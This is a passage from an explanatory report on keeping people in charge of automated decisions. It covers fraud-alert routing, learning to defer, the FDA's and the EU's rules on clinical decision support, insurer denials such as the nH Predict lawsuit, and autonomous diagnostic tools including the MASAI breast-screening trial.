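Analysts' answers on uncertain cases also help train the model. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, argued against choosing cases for that reason. They assumed that a fraud counted as detected only after a person had verified it, so the aim should be to send analysts as few legitimate payments as possible, which favours reviewing the payments with the highest fraud scores. This argument is less persuasive where the bank lets software block obvious frauds without human review.

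A bank can test such choices on simulated payments before applying them to customers. *PixSim* (2026), for example, is an open-source simulator of instant-payment fraud in which analysts have limited capacity.

### Learning to defer

Under the rules above, any free analyst can take the next case. A method called learning to defer trains a model to identify which cases it should decide and which should go to a person. Some versions also choose which person reviews each case.

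Suppose a bank has 100 stolen-card cases and 100 scam cases, and two analysts who can each review 100 cases. Ana gets 5% of stolen-card cases and 30% of scam cases wrong. Ben gets 15% and 10% wrong. If each reviews half of each kind, they make about 30 mistakes in total. If Ana reviews all the stolen-card cases and Ben reviews all the scam cases, they make about 15, without extra staff or time.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for making this kind of assignment, built by researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. A model is first trained to estimate how likely each analyst is to be wrong about a case. The system then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise the total cost of errors, with different costs for missed fraud and false alarms, while keeping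 each analyst's workload within capacity. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods.

The analysts in those tests were synthetic, with decisions generated by software. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a public dataset for this kind of research, with 50 synthetic analysts who have different biases and rely on different features of a case. Simulation lets researchers test many teams cheaply, but real analysts get tired, learn from one another and may resent being sent only scam cases. The 8.4% figure is a reason for a bank to run a trial, but not a sound basis for its budget.

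*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains why real data on analysts is scarce. The original form of learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts mostly see the cases in which the software has little confidence, so nobody knows how they would have done on the others. The 2024 system needs only one analyst's decision per case, but the bank still has to send analysts some cases at random to learn how they handle ordinary ones.

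Data on outcomes is also incomplete, as it is for refused loans, and a victim may take weeks to notice a fraud. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting the software decide cases only in score ranges where randomised audits with known outcomes support automation, and leaving the rest to analysts. Under this rule, a bank could not automate a range just because customers had not complained yet.

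### When the routing score misleads

Every method described so far relies on the score to decide which cases people see. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how unreliable that can be. She had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. In all eight, she flagged any answer with a score below 0.99 for human review.

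The set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but the rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one and 41.0% under another. In the set-up with the 0.9% rate, the model reasoned step by step before answering, and almost all its scores were close to 1, even for answers that disagreed with the human coders. The method of extracting the score may partly explain this, because it sometimes took the score from a point before the model had reached its answer.

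A bank that replaces its model could face the same problem, although Yorke studied sorting questions by topic rather than detecting fraud and did not test any reviewers. If the new model gives every payment a higher score, a threshold that used to send analysts 800 cases might send them 3,000, even if the model is no better at finding fraud. If its scores cluster near zero, the queue could be almost empty, and the bank might mistake that for success.

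The bank should compare the model's fraud scores with outcomes after every update. Of 100 payments that the model rates as 60% likely to be fraudulent, about 60 should turn out to be fraudulent. If only 20 do, the expected costs in the routing formula are also wrong.

### What explanations do for fraud analysts

Feedzai researchers have also tested whether explanations help the analysts who receive the cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment with real transactions, a model already in use and professional analysts. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and then with an explanation of the score as well. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy.

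A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), used a set-up closer to analysts' normal work. Three professional analysts saw the data alone, the data with a score, or the data with a score and one of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed features of the transaction, coloured green if they lowered the score and red if they raised it. The researchers reached very different conclusions from the earlier study and found no evidence that any of the explanations improved the analysts' performance.

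Three analysts are too few to settle the question, but the two studies show how much the answer can depend on the test's design, even in the same line of work and with the same explanation methods. A vendor's trial on simplified cases is therefore weak evidence of whether its explanations will help a bank's own analysts.

### Wrong blocks and usable appeals

The model in the example flags 4,300 legitimate payments a day. If the bank blocks them, some customers will get stuck at a foreign petrol station or fail to pay their staff. Customers with only one account can't pay from another. The bank may underestimate the harm because it gets no complaint from someone who quietly pays with a rival's card.

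The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover fraud detection, so a European customer's protection comes mainly from payments law and, if the block has a serious enough effect, Article 22 of the GDPR. Existing EU and British payment rules let a bank block a card when it suspects fraud. The bank generally has to tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, and it must unblock or replace the card once the reason for the block no longer applies.

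She has to reach someone before she can use these rights. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks a bank will probably need a "real-time human interface", such as branch staff or a telephone service. When a bank asks a payer for more information, the Council of the European Union's text requires a means of contact that is available at all times. The person who answers needs the authority to release the payment.

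If one in ten of the 4,300 customers called and each call took ten minutes, the calls would take about 72 hours of staff time a day, the work of more than ten people. A bank that staffs only for its 800 planned reviews will not have enough people to answer these calls.

The customer also needs a reason she can confirm or deny, such as "you have never paid this account, and someone changed your phone number yesterday," rather than "security concerns." The EU text requires specific reasons for a refusal and, where applicable, the procedure for correcting it. The bank can withhold details that would be illegal to disclose, such as the existence of a SAR. It may also prefer to keep its exact thresholds from fraudsters, but it can still name the facts that led it to block the payment.

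Deadlines are the weakest part of the rules. British banks have the four-day limit on held transfers, and the EU text sets deadlines for telling a customer about a refusal, but its article on refusals sets none for correcting a mistake. A bank should set its own, in hours for a card that someone needs for food or travel. A notice could read:

> We stopped your payment of £640 to J. Harris at 10:42 today. You have not paid this account before, and someone added a new phone to your banking app last night. If you made this payment, call the number on the back of your card. An employee who can release the payment will answer at any hour and decide within two hours of your call. If you did not make the payment, call the same number and we will secure your account.

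The notice refers her to her card because fraudsters send messages that look just like it and supply a number of their own.

An employee reviewing an appeal can also release a payment that should stay blocked. A scam victim may argue sincerely for the payment and give answers that the fraudster has rehearsed with her. Asking "did you authorise this?" will not expose the scam, because she did authorise it. The employee should ask who suggested the payment, how the customer got the account number, and whether anyone told her what to say to the bank. If the answers leave real grounds for suspicion, the employee can keep the block but should explain the suspected scam to the customer and tell her how to challenge the decision.

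## Keeping an AI diagnosis a recommendation

A patient may feel well for a year after software wrongly clears a scan and have no reason to question the result, whereas a shopper whose card fails complains within minutes. Health law therefore relies less on complaints and mostly keeps the decision with a clinician from the start. In the United States, federal device law governs the software, state law governs the practitioner who uses it, and insurance rules govern who may refuse to pay for treatment. A few systems are allowed to decide without a clinician.

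### The four criteria in US device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. Manufacturers of most diagnostic software have to satisfy the FDA before they sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. Exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

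- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

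The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency revised it on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can defend a different reading of the statute.

The exemption replaces the FDA's check before sale with a clinician's check during use. But the fourth criterion requires only that the software enable the clinician's check, so software that explains every recommendation would stay exempt even if a hospital's doctors never opened the explanations. The hospital therefore has to make sure that its doctors review the recommendations.

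### When one recommendation is enough

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. A developer could avoid this by adding options that no sensible doctor would choose. The 2026 version drops that wording, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

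This is enforcement discretion, which is weaker than an exemption. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive still fails the third criterion, and the FDA has said only that it will not enforce its requirements for some of this software. The agency could reverse this policy without a change in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

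Small changes to a product can end the FDA's leniency. That leniency covers software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. It also covers software that recommends a single course of care for chronic back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury.

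Deciding when only one option is appropriate is harder. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and a doctor who sees one antibiotic on the screen can't tell whether the software evaluated a second. Before using the software, a hospital should ask the manufacturer how it handles cases with two reasonable treatments, and test it on some of them.

### Whether the clinician can check the basis

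To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and point out any missing data. The FDA's examples include software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline, so a doctor can check the match.

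Another of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it used or which factors mattered most. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor lacks the details she would need to judge whether those cases resembled her own patients. Software that ranks treatments for depression also fails if it does not provide the full studies behind the ranking or identify those that best match the patient.

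Information about training data probably helps the hospital's buyers more than it helps a doctor treating a patient. The doctor needs to see how the recommendation is linked to facts she can verify, much like the quotations that helped law students check court files. A large language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one, and the rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers should therefore show the source passages alongside the rationale.

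Software for urgent decisions usually fails the fourth criterion, even if it explains its recommendations well, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The FDA is concerned that automation bias may lead her to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software did not prompt her. It therefore regulates sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that takes a radiologist's score for a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a drug, even though a person has already read the scan. Emergency departments can still use such tools.

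### Image software is always a device

The tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image. It remains a device even if a radiologist reviews every result. The same applies to software that measures a nodule on an X-ray or classifies a photographed mole as malignant or benign.

How software is regulated depends on what goes into it. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can benefit from enforcement discretion, but not if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

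A radiologist can check a highlighted area against the scan more easily than a family doctor can check the studies behind a drug recommendation. But she may look less carefully at the unmarked areas, and no explanation will alert her to a finding the software missed. This is a reasonable case for testing image software before sale as well as having someone review its results.

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, so device status does not by itself determine who makes the diagnosis. If the stated use is to assist a radiologist, a hospital that lets the software report scans alone is using it in a way the FDA has not assessed.

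### The position in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU held, under the previous law, that software that uses patients' data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt.

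Under the EU rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in all three classes before they are sold. The table compares four tools, assuming that each does only what the table describes.

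| Software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lists guideline treatments for kidney failure and shows the basis | Exempt | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Recommends the one suitable antibiotic and shows the basis | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Marks suspected bleeding on a CT scan | Device | Device, probably class III |
| Uses a radiologist's score to advise on a stroke drug | Device | Device, probably class III |

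AI that needs a notified body's assessment as a medical device is also high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's oversight duties for such products start in August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for medical devices, including a change in how the AI Act covers them, so buyers should check the law again before the duties start.

In the EU, the requirement that a clinician approve each result comes mainly from national rules on who may practise medicine and, when an automated result seriously affects a patient, from Article 22 of the GDPR. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a certified tool may work unsupervised, even though neither the Medical Device Regulation nor the AI Act requires a clinician's approval for each result.

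### State laws on clinicians and therapy

Texas regulates practitioners directly. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows them to use AI to help with a diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence and no other law prohibits that use. They must review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standard and disclose any diagnostic use of AI to patients. Since January 2026, a separate Texas law has required providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment no later than the day treatment begins, except in an emergency.

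A doctor can meet the duty to review records without checking the diagnosis. She could read an AI-written note, find it clear and consistent, and sign it without looking at the scan it describes. Her professional duty of care may still require her to look at the scan, and a hospital policy can require it explicitly.

Illinois is stricter about therapy. Since August 2025, the state has allowed only licensed professionals to provide it, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Professionals may also use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

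The Illinois law therefore prohibits a chatbot from treating a client for depression even if a therapist reads the transcript every evening, because the client has already had the conversation by then. The strongest argument for the ban is that a person in crisis may act on bad advice within minutes. The strongest objection is that people who have no therapist may be left with a general chatbot, which does not claim to offer therapy and may have fewer safeguards.

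Since January 2026, California has barred software developers from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing care when none is. The software can still give advice, but not under the name of an invented doctor.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

Even when a doctor makes the final diagnosis, an insurer can effectively decide the treatment by refusing to pay for it. American rules on coverage decisions often allow software to approve care but not to refuse it.

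Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*, a physician or another suitable health professional must review any full or partial refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current licence, relevant expertise and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

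In February 2024 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained how its rules apply to algorithms. According to the AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, a Medicare Advantage plan breaks the rules if its algorithm determines coverage from a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations or her clinical notes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMS clarifies Medicare Advantage organizations’ use of AI and algorithms* gives the example of care after a hospital stay. Software may predict how long a patient will need care, but the plan cannot end coverage based on that prediction. It must assess her condition before it sends notice that coverage will end.

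Suppose the software predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility after a hip fracture, but on day 17 she still can't get out of bed without help. A reviewer who writes "predicted stay complete" has not assessed her condition. If the reviewer instead found that she could walk and manage safely at home, the reviewer could end her coverage, even on the date the software predicted.

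California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar rules to insurers that the state regulates. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool used must consider the patient's own circumstances, not just group data. Texas bars reviewers from using automated systems to make refusals, even in part. Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

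### The nH Predict case

The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool owned by UnitedHealth, concerns whether such a review took place. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs, including the estate of Gene Lokken, allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny coverage in place of doctors. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

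UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool guides discussions about the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not yet decided who is right.

In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explains that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that promises human review can therefore be sued for breaking that promise, whether or not its algorithm is accurate.

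The order also shows what evidence can reveal how a review works in practice. UnitedHealth must disclose documents on whether its developers designed the tool to replace physicians, how the company trained staff, and how its internal AI board oversaw the tool. It must also hand over performance and pay records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay. It does not have to produce the source code.

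Incentives are central to the allegations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projection of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, an employee could extend some stays but would need to shorten others to compensate.

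The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People often cite the 90% as the tool's error rate, but these figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The 180 reversals are still troubling, and so few patients appeal that the insurer cannot rely on appeals to find its mistakes.

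The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). They argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, that patients had overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review it promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with a doctrine that can bar claims over prices filed with regulators. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients of another insurer, Cigna, asked a California court on 30 October to let them sue over automated denials as a class of three million.

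### Diabetic eye screening

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to give a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. A worker in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

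The developer tested the system before the FDA authorised it, in a trial with 900 participants at ten primary-care sites. The researchers could analyse results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The system flagged 173 of those 198, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Both results beat targets the researchers had set in advance.

The system therefore missed 25 people, about one in eight of those with the disease. This was acceptable partly because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients should return within a year, and partly because many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations. The same miss rate would be indefensible in a system that detects bleeding in the brain. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and the software did not look for other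 conditions such as glaucoma.

The system's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for diagnostic errors when clinics use the product as authorised, and that it carries malpractice insurance. Accepting liability makes sense because the family doctor who owns the camera may be unable to interpret the photographs. The clinic would still be responsible for its own failures, such as not passing on a referral.

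### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

In 2022 ChestLink, software made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. It sends all other images to a radiologist. Oxipit's introduction process starts with an audit of a hospital's past images, and people then supervise the software's reports for a period before it works alone.

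Researchers in Denmark tested the tool on past X-rays from 1,529 patients, of whom 1,100 had some abnormality. It sent 1,090 of these to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, so it could have reported about 8% of all the X-rays correctly by itself.

The tool also wrongly cleared ten abnormal images, about 8% of the 130 it cleared. In the eye trial, 4% of the 581 cleared patients had the disease, although that system's sensitivity was much lower. The difference comes largely from the base rate, which was 72% in the Danish sample and 24% in the eye trial. A hospital considering such a tool should therefore measure what share of the images the tool would clear are abnormal, and how serious those misses are, since some abnormalities on a chest X-ray need no treatment.

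Even if an AI system is certified, the law may still require a person to read the image. EU radiation-protection rules make a practitioner responsible for evaluating the outcome of a medical X-ray, though countries may apply them differently. Liability is also partly unsettled. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, but only for products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. The hospital's contract should state who pays if an image the AI cleared turns out to show a tumour.

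### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is gathering evidence on AI prescription renewals while patients use the system. The Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions in its January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company Doctronic is allowed to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients confirm their identity, and a chatbot asks about their symptoms, other medicines and changes in their medical history.

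Doctors review the AI's renewals for the first patients before it works alone. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes three phases over 12 months. A physician checks the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, then physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article first published by JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs.

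If 250 patients each renewed one of the 192 drugs, there would be an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one case in 500, there would be about a 60% chance that 250 cases would include no such mistake. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would be a much better test, though it could still miss a rare mistake with one drug.

A state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's own data showed the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports weaker results from the pilot's first five months, when the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, and physicians would reject about 65 of them. Some of these rejections might reflect differences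 of opinion rather than dangerous errors. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. Doctors were still checking the AI's work when Fierce Healthcare reported the results.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the pilot in April. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and complained that the state had not consulted it. The board is right that a patient can stay on an unsuitable drug for years if nobody reassesses her. But a hurried doctor may also renew a prescription without much thought, so the pilot should be compared with how clinics actually handle refills.

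The chatbot depends heavily on what patients report. A woman who does not know that her latest blood test showed poor kidney function can't mention it. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

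Utah's liability terms protect patients and the state better than they protect the company. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves harmed patients free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic. The state and its agencies, except the professional licensing division, keep the same right. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state AI office and the licensing division that arise from the company's work in the pilot. It must report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, and tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of. Either the state AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

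The agreement doesn't waive federal law. According to the FDA's guidance, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals is a device. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that interviews patients and renews their prescriptions, but Utah cannot decide that for the FDA.

The case for letting an AI system act alone is strongest for the eye screener, of the three. It was tested in a trial before authorisation, it does one narrow job, and its maker accepts responsibility for its errors. The X-ray tool's job is also narrow, but a hospital has to test it locally and have a clear contract. Utah's renewals cover many drugs and patients, so the results to date justify continuing the physicians' review.

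### A hospital policy clause

The clause below keeps decisions with a clinician unless the hospital has approved a specific exception. A legal adviser should add any local rules on consent and disclosure.

An AI result is a recommendation. A clinician licensed to make the diagnosis or treatment decision examines the original image, test or record, not just an AI summary, before she adopts the result, and she may reject it without anyone's approval. Staff use each tool only for the patients and purposes that its regulator or manufacturer specifies. If an emergency tool raises an alarm, staff may begin urgent preparations at once, but a clinician decides on treatment. If the tool raises no alarm or is unavailable, staff continue with normal care. The medical director may allow a named tool to issue a result without review only if the law and the tool's authorised use permit it. In her written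 approval, she states which patients and results it covers, the evidence from this hospital's own patients, how many unreviewed results a clinician will check each month, the error rate at which the hospital will stop the practice, and who is liable for a wrong result. The approval ends after 12 months, or when the manufacturer changes the software in a way that could affect results, unless the director renews it. The hospital tells patients when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment. If no clinician will review the result, the hospital tells them before the test and offers a clinician's review instead.

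Under the 12-month limit, someone has to look at the evidence again, including the results of the monthly checks. If half of the patients accept the offer of a clinician's review, an autonomous tool will save little time, but the hospital will have learned that many of its patients do not want the tool.

### What the patient's record needs

The record should let another clinician work out later what the software reported and what a person decided. It needs:

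- the name and version of the tool, and the image or data it analysed;
- the result as the clinician saw it, with the time and any warning about missing data;
- who examined the original, when, and what she found;
- whether she formed her view before or after seeing the result;
- the decision, with a short reason;
- what the hospital told the patient about the AI.

An entry for the brain-scan tool might read:

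> On the 14:05 head CT, version 3.2 of the haemorrhage tool marked a possible bleed on the left side, with a probability of 81%. No data were missing. Dr Osei read the scan at 14:09, after seeing the mark. She found calcification, unchanged since the scan of March 2024, and no bleeding. The patient received no treatment for haemorrhage. Dr Osei told the patient that the hospital had used AI and explained when to return.

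The reason in this entry is specific enough for a second radiologist to check against the earlier scan, unlike "Reviewed, disagree with AI." If the tool issues a result alone, the record should show that no clinician reviewed it and include the name of the person responsible for arranging the next test.

Some clinicians will worry that a lawyer could use such an entry against them if the tool was right. That risk is real, but a clinician who gave a sound reason at the time is easier to defend than one whose record contains only a signature. The hospital should also keep the original result when the manufacturer updates the software, because running the new version on the old scan may give a different answer from the one Dr Osei saw.

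## Dividing the work between clinician and AI

A hospital that leaves the diagnosis to a clinician still has to decide whether she examines a scan before seeing the AI's result, and whether she examines every scan. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can catch the AI's error | Who can catch the clinician's error | Cost in the clinician's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads first, then sees the AI's result | The clinician, who already has her own finding | The AI, if it analyses the case independently | A full reading, plus time to settle disagreements |
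| Clinician sees both together | The clinician, but the AI may influence where she looks | The AI, by marking what she might overlook | Less, if checking a mark is quicker than searching |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Whoever reads the case | The AI, and a second reader where there is one | Depends on how many cases get a second reader |
| AI settles clear cases and refers the rest | Nobody in the settled cases, unless the hospital samples them | The AI, but only in the referred cases | None for the settled cases |

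The last arrangement saves the most time. Examples are the autonomous eye screener and the chest X-ray tool that reports normal images on its own.

### Reading before or after the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested the order of reading with 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case and list where its analysis differed from the doctor's.

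The 43 doctors who answered first scored an average of 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The 27 who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, although the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer excluding doctors who did not follow the instructions.

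That extra minute or so gives the hospital a record of how the AI changed doctors' decisions. After seeing its analysis, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A hospital that shows doctors the AI's result from the start cannot count either kind of case.

The order affected the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4 listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, but 3% of the time when it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, so the software should finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

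Some breast-screening studies keep the radiologists' readings completely separate from the AI's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score then went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. The AI could catch cancers the readers missed, and the conference could reject the AI's false alarms, but this saved no reading time.

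Sorting by risk can save time by changing the order of the queue, which matters in emergencies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes a trial at four stroke centres where software checked CT scans for blocked arteries and alerted the team through a group chat. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner. Sorting can also save time by changing how many people read each scan, as it did in the largest trial of AI in breast screening.

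### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether one radiologist could read the scans alone for most women if AI sorted them first. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to switch the marks on only after reading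 the scan themselves.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These include cancers the radiologists missed and cancers that grew afterwards. The table combines the two papers' results.

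| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and called back almost the same number of healthy women. They made about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. The researchers counted readings and conferences rather than minutes, so the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller than 44%.

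The interval cancers show that the new procedure was safe by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so they met their target, but the fall could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also describes the fall as nonsignificant.

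Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment would do more harm than good. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and none of the increase was in the lowest-risk type of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

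### What MASAI does not measure

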